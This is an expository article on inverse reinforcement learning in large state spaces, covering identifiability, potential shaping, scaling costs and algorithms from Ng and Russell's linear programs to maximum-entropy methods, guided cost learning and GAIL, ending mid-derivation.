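# Inverse reinforcement learning in large state spaces: its limits and the attempts to extend it

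## What inverse reinforcement learning asks and what it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from the observed behaviour of an agent such as a driver, a foraging bee or a robot arm, a reward function that would explain that behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour.

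In 1964, decades before IRL had its name, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal policies, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists have worked since the 1980s on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they independently arrived at similar mathematics. In machine learning, the problem dates from a three-page abstract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formalized the problem and proposed three algorithms, which they tried on simple test problems.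 Much of the research since then has tried to make IRL work where there are far too many states to list, as in driving or robot control.

### The forward problem

IRL methods usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with a set of states and a set of actions. Its dynamics, P(s′|s,a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The reward function r(s,a) gives the reward for taking a in s, though in many papers it depends on the state alone. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10. Some papers replace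 the discount with a horizon, a fixed number of steps after which the process ends.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

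The sum runs over all next states s′. The expression in brackets is the action value, or Q-value, of a in s, which is the total future reward expected after taking that action and then following a given policy, here the best one. An optimal agent always picks an action with the highest Q-value.

Planning means computing these values for a given reward and dynamics. In a finite MDP the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any initial guess for V. Each round puts the current guess into the right-hand side and takes the result as the next guess. This multiplies the error by at most γ, so progress can be slow when γ is close to 1.

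### The inverse problem, and why anyone wants the reward

In Russell's version of the problem, the inputs are measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of its physical environment, including its own body. The task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In Ng and Russell's MDP formulation, the states, actions, dynamics, discount factor and an optimal policy are given, and the task is to find the reward r for which that policy is optimal.

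Behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on pairs of states and actions, is enough to repeat the agent's behaviour in the same surroundings. Recovering r is useful when the surroundings change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cloned policy fits the dynamics in which it was demonstrated, while a reward can in principle transfer to others. For example, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) notes that slightly noisier transitions can make a learned policy useless, but they do not change the agent's goal, so a learner that has the reward can plan again. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that the expert's best policy may not be best for a machine with different capabilities.

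Economists make the same argument about public policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that a statistical model of past buying habits could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the same people would buy and trade cars under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises more revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions.

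The other motive is to understand the agent. Ng and Russell wanted a way to determine the reward that a "natural system" optimises, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list bee foraging and birdsong among the examples. Here the reward itself is the finding, because a biologist with a model that perfectly predicted a bee's next flower might still not know how the bee weighs nectar against distance.

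Ng and Russell also considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In chess, for example, the reward can be stated briefly as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas nobody can write down a strong policy in a sentence. The claim about transfer applies to the agent's true reward, and an IRL method may return a different one.

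### The classical assumptions

Ng and Russell's first algorithm is a linear program that selects one reward among those that fit the given policy. It relies on five assumptions that later work has tried to weaken.

The first is that the observer can enumerate the states. The method is tabular: it stores a separate number for each one.

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the dynamics are known for every action in every state, including actions the agent never takes. This includes the assumption, which economists call rational expectations, that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. Behaviour depends on both beliefs and rewards, so a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis that inferred beliefs instead of rewards. A server's reward is fairly clear, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the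 researchers could treat it as given and infer what servers believed about the effect of serving to one side or the other.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the discount factor, γ, is known too, and the rewards it infers can depend on that value. Suppose an agent passes up a reward of 1 now for a larger one ten steps later. If γ is 0.9, the later reward must be worth at least 2.9 to the agent. If γ is 0.95, 1.7 is enough. An observer who sees only this choice cannot tell whether the agent is patient or values the later reward highly.

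Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent always acts optimally, so if it takes two different actions in the same state, both must be equally good. Human data quickly contradict this assumption, because people in the same recorded state routinely make different choices.

The last assumption is that the observer knows what the agent does in every state. Demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions) normally cover only a fraction of the states.

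Ng and Russell relaxed some of these assumptions themselves. Their second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of given features, which allows for infinitely many states, and their third works from a finite set of trajectories, which they called the more realistic case. The classical set-up is still the standard starting point. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) poses IRL for a known, finite MDP with a known policy, and leaves large state spaces to sampling or function approximation. The short proposal *IRL in General Environments* points out that IRL also assumes, often without stating it, that someone has already converted raw observations into a record of the agent's actions.

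### A worked example with two states

Suppose there are two states, L and R, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always do what their names suggest. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward depends only on the state, and is x in L and y in R. The agent switches in L and stays in R. What are x and y?

In R the agent collects y forever, so V(R) = y + 0.9y + 0.81y + … = 10y. In L it collects x once and then moves to R, so V(L) = x + 0.9 × 10y = x + 9y. With more states, one would use matrices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the general formula V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T holds the transition probabilities under the policy and R now denotes the list of rewards. The formula yields the same two values here.

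The behaviour is optimal only if neither deviation does better. Leaving R for one step and then returning is worth y + 0.9(x + 9y) = 0.9x + 9.1y, which is no better than 10y exactly when y ≥ x. Staying in L for one extra step is worth x + 0.9(x + 9y) = 1.9x + 8.1y, which is no better than x + 9y under the same condition. So the observer can infer from the behaviour only that y is at least x.

The rewards that satisfy this condition form the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. This set is half of the plane. It includes x = 0, y = 1, an agent that likes R, and x = −1, y = 0, an agent that dislikes L and is indifferent to R. If a third state with reward 0.5 became available, the first agent would stay in R and the second would move to the new state. The set also includes x = y = 0. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving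 Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it can always explain what the agent does. The optimality assumption can even rule out every other explanation. If the agent stayed in L once and switched on all other occasions, both actions would have to be optimal there, which is possible only if x = y.

A method can therefore run without trouble, reproduce the agent's behaviour and still return the wrong reward. Common ways of scoring IRL do not always distinguish reproducing the behaviour from recovering the reward. Arora and Doshi recommend inverse learning error, which is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the agent's policy and the policy that the learned reward produces. This is a sensible measure of performance, but in the two-state problem every guess with y above x has an error of zero, however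 far it is from the true reward.

### Potential shaping

Some of this ambiguity has a general form. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + h(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′)

This is potential shaping, which adds a function h of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted expected value of h at the next state. In the expected discounted return, the term subtracted at each step cancels the term added at the next, leaving only h of the starting state. Every Q-value in state s therefore changes by h(s), so the ranking of the actions and the best policy stay the same.

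The new reward can look very different from the old one. For example, if x = 0, y = 1, h(L) = 10 and h(R) = 0, the shaped reward is 10 for switching out of L, 1 for staying in L, 1 for staying in R and −8 for switching out of R. Moving between states now seems to matter much more than being in either one, yet the best policy is still to go to R and stay there. The half-plane of candidates did not include this reward, because it depends on the action, so allowing such rewards makes the feasible set larger still.

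Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They used the opposite sign for h, which makes no difference because h is arbitrary. They also showed that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. The guarantee holds only while the dynamics stay the same.

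### Four ways of failing to scale

Large problems defeat IRL methods for four different reasons, and a remedy for one often leaves the others in place.

Computation is the most familiar obstacle. Most IRL methods search through candidate rewards and solve the MDP again for each one, and according to Arora and Doshi this planning step takes up most of the running time. With |S| states and |A| actions, one round of substitution in the Bellman equation takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, and evaluating a single policy exactly takes about |S|³. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Six continuous variables, cut into ten intervals each, make a million states, and evaluating one policy exactly then takes around 10¹⁸ operations unless the problem has structure to exploit. Rawat and Rust credit Chow and Tsitsiklis with showing that no algorithm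 for continuous problems in general can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Neural networks and random sampling may avoid it for some classes of problem.

The observer must also know the environment's dynamics, and more computing power cannot replace that knowledge. The observer cannot conclude anything from the agent's staying in R without knowing what switching would have done. A full table of transition probabilities has |S|² × |A| entries, and in traffic these would have to account for the reactions of other drivers. Methods that don't use the table need a substitute, such as a simulator, recorded transitions or permission to experiment in the environment.

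A larger state space also requires more demonstrations for the same coverage. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved that in the worst case, the number of expert samples needed to estimate the feasible reward set grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state.

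The remaining limit is on what the data can determine, and it applies to problems of any size. In the two-state problem, the computation takes only a few lines, the dynamics are known and the record of behaviour is complete, yet half the plane of possible rewards still fits that behaviour. Cao and colleagues make the general point that perfect knowledge of the optimal policy does not fully identify the reward. An aspect of the reward is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would determine it. Villin and colleagues describe the rest as directions in which the reward can change without affecting the agent's behaviour, so further trajectories give no information about them. Potential shaping produces such directions, as do states the agent cannot reach under the given dynamics, since their rewards could be anything.

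## The first algorithms, 2000 to 2008, and what confined them to small state spaces

Much of the later work on IRL builds on four algorithms from 2000 to 2008. They differ mainly in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour, and each drops at least one of the classical assumptions. All four rely on planning or policy evaluation over the whole state space, and nearly every version repeats it for each candidate reward.

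### Ng and Russell's linear programs

The simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is a finite MDP with a known optimal policy. If the reward depends only on the state, a vector R with one number per state describes it fully. Relabeling the actions in each state so that the agent always takes a₁ simplifies the notation. If P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, then the policy's values are V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R.

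Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for optimality in a few lines. The policy is optimal if no other action has a higher Q-value in any state. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so that term cancels and only the expected value of the next state matters. This means that P_a₁V must be at least as large as P_aV in every row. Substituting for V gives

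(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

This gives |S| × (|A| − 1) linear inequalities in the rewards. In the two-state problem, a₁ means switching in L and staying in R, so it always leads to R, while the other action always leads to L. Both inequalities therefore reduce to V(R) ≥ V(L), which holds when y ≥ x, as before.

To pick one reward from this set, Ng and Russell solve a linear program, which maximises an objective under linear constraints. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the objective as

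Σ over states s of min over a ≠ a₁ of [ (P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ] − λ Σ |R(s)|

where P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The constraints are the inequalities above and a limit, R_max, on the size of each reward. The expression in square brackets is proportional to the gap in Q-value between a₁ and a, so the program looks for a reward that gives the agent's action a wide margin over the next best one. Without the limit, multiplying all the rewards by ten would always widen the margin tenfold. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states.

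In the two-state problem, the margin is y − x in both states. If R_max is 1, the program returns x = −1, y = 1 for any penalty weight λ below 2, and x = y = 0 for any λ above 2. It gives the same answer whether the agent likes R (x = 0, y = 1) or dislikes L (x = −1, y = 0). Ng and Russell described both the margin and the penalty as heuristics. The example shows why, since both help select a reward without adding any evidence about the agent.

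The program also depends on accurate transition probabilities, and Komanduru and Honorio studied what happens when an observer estimates them from samples. If every non-zero candidate reward leaves the agent's action tied with another in some state, a small estimation error can overturn the result, and no finite number of samples is enough. If some reward makes the policy strictly best, a modified program needs on the order of n² log(nk) samples for n states and k actions. Even then, it guarantees only that the agent's policy is optimal for the recovered reward.

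In the version for large or infinite state spaces, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s). The value of the agent's policy is therefore also a weighted sum, V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, where Vᵢ is the policy's value when φᵢ alone is the reward. This keeps the inequalities linear in the weights α. An infinite state space would produce infinitely many inequalities, so the program uses a sample of states. It also penalises violations instead of forbidding them because, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain, there may be no weights that make the policy exactly optimal.

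An observer who has only recorded trajectories has to compare the agent's total reward with that of other policies. There are usually far too many to check them all. Even a 5 by 5 grid with four actions has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, policies that take a single fixed action in each state. IISc's lecture notes, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest adding policies to the comparison one at a time, as Ng and Russell's third algorithm does. According to The Gradient, the algorithm starts with one random policy and estimates total rewards by averaging over sampled runs. A linear program finds the reward weights that give the agent the largest advantage over the policies collected so far. The algorithm then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. The Brown University lecturer considers this algorithm not very practical or efficient, but still an important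 first step.

The test problems were small. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, reimplemented two of them. One is a 5 by 5 grid on which the agent walks from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, with a 30% chance of a random move at each step. Shaz-5 closely approximated the true reward on this grid, which suits the penalty well because the true reward is zero in all but one of the 25 states. The other is the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Its state space is continuous but has only two variables, position and velocity.

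### Abbeel and Ng: matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set themselves a different goal, which was to perform as well as an expert. They assumed that the reward is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1. The list w holds their unknown weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

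μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The policy's expected total reward is then w·μ(π).

In the two-state problem, let one feature mark L and the other R. An agent that starts in L has feature expectations of (1, 9) and earns x + 9y. Any other policy with feature expectations of (1, 9) also earns x + 9y, whatever x and y are. The same reasoning works for an approximate match. If μ(π) is within a distance ε of the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, then

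|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every w that the assumptions allow. The expert's true weights are among these, so the learner does not need to know which they are.

The algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Choose any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, t.
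3. Stop if t is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same problem as finding the widest gap between two sets of points, which support vector machines solve. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs only a geometric projection.

When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert under the true reward. A person can either pick a policy by inspection or mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's. The algorithm does not have to find the right w in either case, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may not. The expert does not have to be optimal either, because the guarantee is relative to the expert's performance.

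The number of demonstrations this guarantee requires depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. It is 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total, this is about 100,000 demonstrations.

In practice, the method needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a 128 by 128 grid (16,384 states). They divided the grid into 64 square regions, gave each region its own feature and placed rewards in a few of them. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while a learner that copied the expert's action in each state seen in the demonstrations needed many more.

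They also built a highway simulator in which one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, they chose a policy for each style by inspection, and each policy reproduced its style.

The weights behind these policies mostly made sense, penalising collisions for the "nice" driver and rewarding them for the "nasty" one. But in one demonstration, the driver's instruction was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars. The selected weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although nothing in the instruction favoured left over right and the driver never entered either lane. The difference between the left and right weights did not matter for imitation, but it could affect which way the car went if an obstacle blocked the middle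 lane.

### Ramachandran and Amir: a probability for every reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and giving each one a probability. This requires a model of how likely the agent is to take each action if R is its reward. Theirs is a Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their optimal Q-values:

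P(a|s,R) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ over actions b of exp(αQ*(s,b))

Here α sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches an optimal agent. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each reward in light of the demonstrations:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × …

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward R before any demonstration, and (s₁,a₁), (s₂,a₂) and so on are the recorded states and actions. An action that would be a mistake under a given reward now makes that reward less likely instead of ruling it out.

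In the two-state problem, the gap in Q-value between the two actions is 0.9(y − x) in either state. With α = 1 and y − x = 1, the agent switches out of L about 71% of the time. An observer who knows α can therefore estimate the size of y − x from how often the agent makes mistakes, whereas optimal behaviour reveals only its sign. The observer still cannot distinguish x = 0, y = 1 from x = −1, y = 0 from the demonstrations, because both give the same action probabilities and only the prior can favour one over the other.

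The posterior has no simple formula for its mean, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It moves through a grid of possible reward lists and keeps track of the optimal policy for its current position. At each step, PolicyWalk

1. picks a neighbouring reward list at random;
2. computes the Q-values of the current policy under that reward;
3. if some action now beats the policy's choice, finds the new optimal policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it; and
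4. moves to the new reward with probability 1 if its posterior probability is higher, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio of new to old.

Policy iteration starts from the old policy, which usually needs only a few changes. The average of the samples estimates the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for this mean minimises the expected loss in value over the posterior, so one final round of planning turns the samples into a policy.

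They also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof has two weaknesses. It requires rewards to shrink in proportion to 1/|S|, which, at a fixed α, makes the modelled agent almost indifferent between its actions when there are many states. It also treats the denominator of P(a|s,R) as a constant, although it depends on R. As a result, adding the same amount to every reward makes the demonstrations seem more likely, even though it doesn't affect behaviour.

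Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. They used two imperfect simulated agents, one that had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were much closer to the true rewards and led to better policies. The experiment tested reward recovery directly, which is not possible with Abbeel and Ng's driving test or taxi data, but it used problems small enough to solve thousands of times. Researchers have since looked for Bayesian methods that explore the posterior with less computation.

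### Ziebart and colleagues: maximum entropy

When an expert makes mistakes, many different mixtures of policies match the expert's features, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no way to choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by choosing a probability distribution over whole paths. Let f(ζ) be the total features along a path ζ, and let f̃ be the average total in the demonstrations. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), among all those whose average features equal f̃. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so maximizing it adds no preference between paths beyond what the features require.

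Suppose first that the dynamics are deterministic. To find the distribution, attach a multiplier θ to the condition on the features and a multiplier η to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Then set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0

The solution is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, because θ·f(ζ) is the total reward along the path ζ. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.7) times as likely. An agent that chooses paths this way is soft-optimal, meaning that it maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its policy.

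Fitting θ means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood per path is L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient of L is the observed feature counts minus the counts the model predicts. If real drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. L is concave, so following the gradient cannot end at a local maximum below the global one.

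The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts without listing them. The backward pass starts with Z_s = 1 in every terminal state and repeatedly applies

Z_s,a = exp(r(s)) × Σ P(s′|s,a) Z_s′, and Z_s = Σ over actions of Z_s,a

Z_s is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from s, and the ratio Z_s,a / Z_s is the probability of taking action a in s. The forward pass starts from the agent's initial state and uses these probabilities to compute how likely the agent is to be in each state at each later step. Summing the state probabilities over time gives D_s, the expected number of visits to s. The expected feature counts are then Σ D_s f_s, where f_s lists the features of s. Both passes go through the whole state space many times, and every change to θ requires running both again.

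The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models can make different predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. Their soft-optimal model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses between the two first roads with equal probability, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each.

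With random dynamics, the 2008 method is only an approximation, because it assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Its backward pass averages exponentiated values, which overvalues risky actions. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, the method values it at about 9.3 instead of 5. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version, corrects this by using the expected value of the next state. Gleave and Toyer (2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

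Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to the roads around Pittsburgh, a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers, and the reward had 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of its distance on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.3% for a Boltzmann-rational model. The drivers' true reward was unknown, so the test could measure how well the model predicted routes but not whether the 22 weights were right.

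### What repeated planning costs

Apart from Ng and Russell's programs for a known policy, all these methods consist of an outer search over rewards with planning inside it.

| Algorithm | Step of the outer search | Work inside each step | Classical assumptions relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from trajectories | New weights from a linear program | Find an optimal policy | Complete policy known |
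| Abbeel and Ng | New weights with the widest margin | Find an optimal policy | Complete policy known, optimal agent |
| Ramachandran and Amir | Move to a neighbouring reward | Evaluate the current policy and replan if an action beats it | Complete policy known, optimal agent |
| Ziebart and colleagues | Gradient step on the weights | Backward and forward passes | Complete policy known, optimal agent |

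These algorithms all take the discount factor or horizon as given and need either known dynamics or a simulator. When they plan exactly, they also need to enumerate the states. For example, Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator had continuous positions, but they solved a discretized version of it.

One sweep of planning (a round of Bellman updates) takes 4 × 100² = 40,000 multiplications on a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, if any state can follow any other. If the state is instead described by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, states, and a sweep takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications.

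If planning takes 100 sweeps and the outer search tries 1,000 rewards, the grid requires 4 billion multiplications in total and the problem with 20 features requires 4.4 × 10¹⁷. A computer that does a trillion multiplications a second would take four thousandths of a second for the grid and about five days for the 20 features. With ten more yes-or-no features, it would take more than 14,000 years. Planning can also need far more than 100 sweeps. A hundred sweeps shrink the initial error by a factor of nearly 40,000 when γ is 0.9, but the same reduction takes about 1,050 sweeps when γ is 0.99.

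Most real problems need less computation than this because their dynamics are sparse, meaning each action can lead to only a few next states. If there are at most five, a sweep over the million states takes about 21 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion, and the whole job takes about two seconds instead of five days. Sparsity also made the Pittsburgh problem feasible. Each of its 900,000 actions leads to exactly one road segment, so a sweep takes about 900,000 multiplications, whereas dense dynamics would require about 270 billion. Ziebart and colleagues saved more time by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good paths. The same sparse structure later allowed exact planning on a road network of 200 million states.

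Sparse dynamics remove one factor of |S|, but the other remains, and |S| doubles with every yes-or-no feature added to the state. With 40 such features there are about 1.1 trillion states, and storing a single four-byte value for each would take more than four terabytes.

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features makes the outer search much smaller, since 20 weights can replace a million separate rewards, and in Abbeel and Ng's analysis it also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. But it leaves the planner with just as many states. An action's value depends on where it leads, and states with the same reward can lead to very different places. On the 128 by 128 grid, all 256 cells in a region share one reward, so 64 weights describe the entire reward function. But a cell on the edge of an empty region may be one step from a rewarding region, while a cell on the far side is 16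 steps away. The two cells have different values and may call for different actions, so the planner has to treat all 16,384 cells separately.

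## Neural rewards and sampled policies in place of exact planning, from 2015

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, someone has to choose the features, and the planner still has to deal with every state. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers replaced the features with neural networks and exact planning with policies that learn from sampled experience. IRL could then run on simulated robots with hundreds of state variables. These methods imitated experts well, but some recovered no reward.

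### A neural network as the reward

Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner kept the maximum-entropy model in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), but let a neural network with weights θ compute the reward r_θ(s) of each state. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-likelihood becomes

∇L(θ) = Σ over states s of (D̃_s − D_s) ∇r_θ(s)

where D̃_s is the average number of visits to s in the demonstrations and D_s is the number the model expects. When r_θ(s) = θ·φ(s), the gradient ∇r_θ(s) is just φ(s), and the formula reduces to Ziebart and colleagues' difference in feature counts.

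A network can represent preferences that a weighted sum cannot. For example, a driver may like dirt tracks and paved roads equally in dry weather but avoid dirt tracks in the rain. No fixed weights on "dirt" and "rain" can express this, because the effect of one depends on the other.

However, L is no longer concave in θ, so training can end at a local maximum. Planning also takes no less computation than before, because the backward and forward passes still compute D_s. The method therefore needs a finite state space and known dynamics, as Tucker, Gleave and Russell point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018). Fu, Luo and Levine write in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that Wulfmeier and colleagues evaluated the method only on simple problems that exact planning could solve.

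### Guided cost learning: sampling the paths

In the maximum-entropy model, the purpose of all this planning is to compute the normalising constant Z(θ), the sum of exp(R_θ(ζ)) over all paths ζ, and its gradient. Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimated it from samples instead in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). (A cost is a negative reward.) If a policy generates M paths, each with probability q(ζ), then

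Z(θ) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R_θ(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ)

This is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the policy's tendency to take some paths more often than others. The same weights, wⱼ = exp(R_θ(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ), give the gradient:

∇L(θ) ≈ average of ∇R_θ over the demonstrations − Σ wⱼ ∇R_θ(ζⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the policy that generates the samples. Suppose there are 1,000 paths, 999 with a total reward of 0 and one with a total reward of 10. Z is then 999 + e¹⁰, or about 23,000. A policy that picks paths uniformly will probably miss the good one in 100 tries, and the estimate is then 1,000, which is 23 times too small. If the good path turns up once, the estimate is almost ten times too large. A policy that takes the good path half the time typically gives an estimate within about 10% of Z.

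The ideal policy would take each path with probability proportional to exp(R_θ(ζ)), as a soft-optimal agent does. Finding this policy exactly would require solving the planning problem again. Guided cost learning avoids that by training the policy alongside the reward. After each change to the reward, it improves the policy a little, so the samples stay close to the paths with high reward.

This procedure doesn't need a table of transition probabilities, because the same transition probabilities appear in the path's probability under the model and its probability under the policy, and they cancel in wⱼ. That leaves the reward along the path and the policy's action probabilities, which the learner knows. The learner only has to act in the environment, or a simulator, and record what happens.

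Boularias and colleagues had already used sampled paths in 2011, but with a reward that was linear in known features. Tucker and colleagues describe guided cost learning as the first algorithm to learn non-linear rewards over an infinite state space with unknown dynamics.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner that only wants to imitate should learn a reward first. Their argument uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

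ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

In the two-state problem, an expert that starts in L has an occupancy of 1 for switching in L, 9 for staying in R and 0 for everything else. Matching the expert's occupancy measure guarantees the expert's total reward, as matching feature expectations does, but for any reward function. Each occupancy measure also corresponds to exactly one policy.

Ho and Ermon proved that if maximum causal entropy IRL places no restriction on the reward, reinforcement learning on the recovered reward yields a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. In the problem of matching the two measures, the reward acts as the Lagrange multipliers, penalising the learner for taking an action in a given state more or less often than the expert does. An imitator can therefore try to match occupancy measures directly.

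Exact matching is a bad idea with limited data, since it would forbid every action that the demonstrations happen to omit. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, uses a softer comparison borrowed from generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce realistic images and another to detect fakes. Here the detector, or discriminator, estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the expert and not the learner. (Ho and Ermon label the two the other way round.) The algorithm alternates between two updates:

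1. Adjust the discriminator to increase the average of log D on the expert's data plus the average of log(1 − D) on the learner's.
2. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward.

For the policy update, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one step.

To see what the discriminator learns, consider a single pair (s,a). It contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) to the discriminator's objective, where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and the learner's occupancies. Setting the derivative to zero gives

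D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

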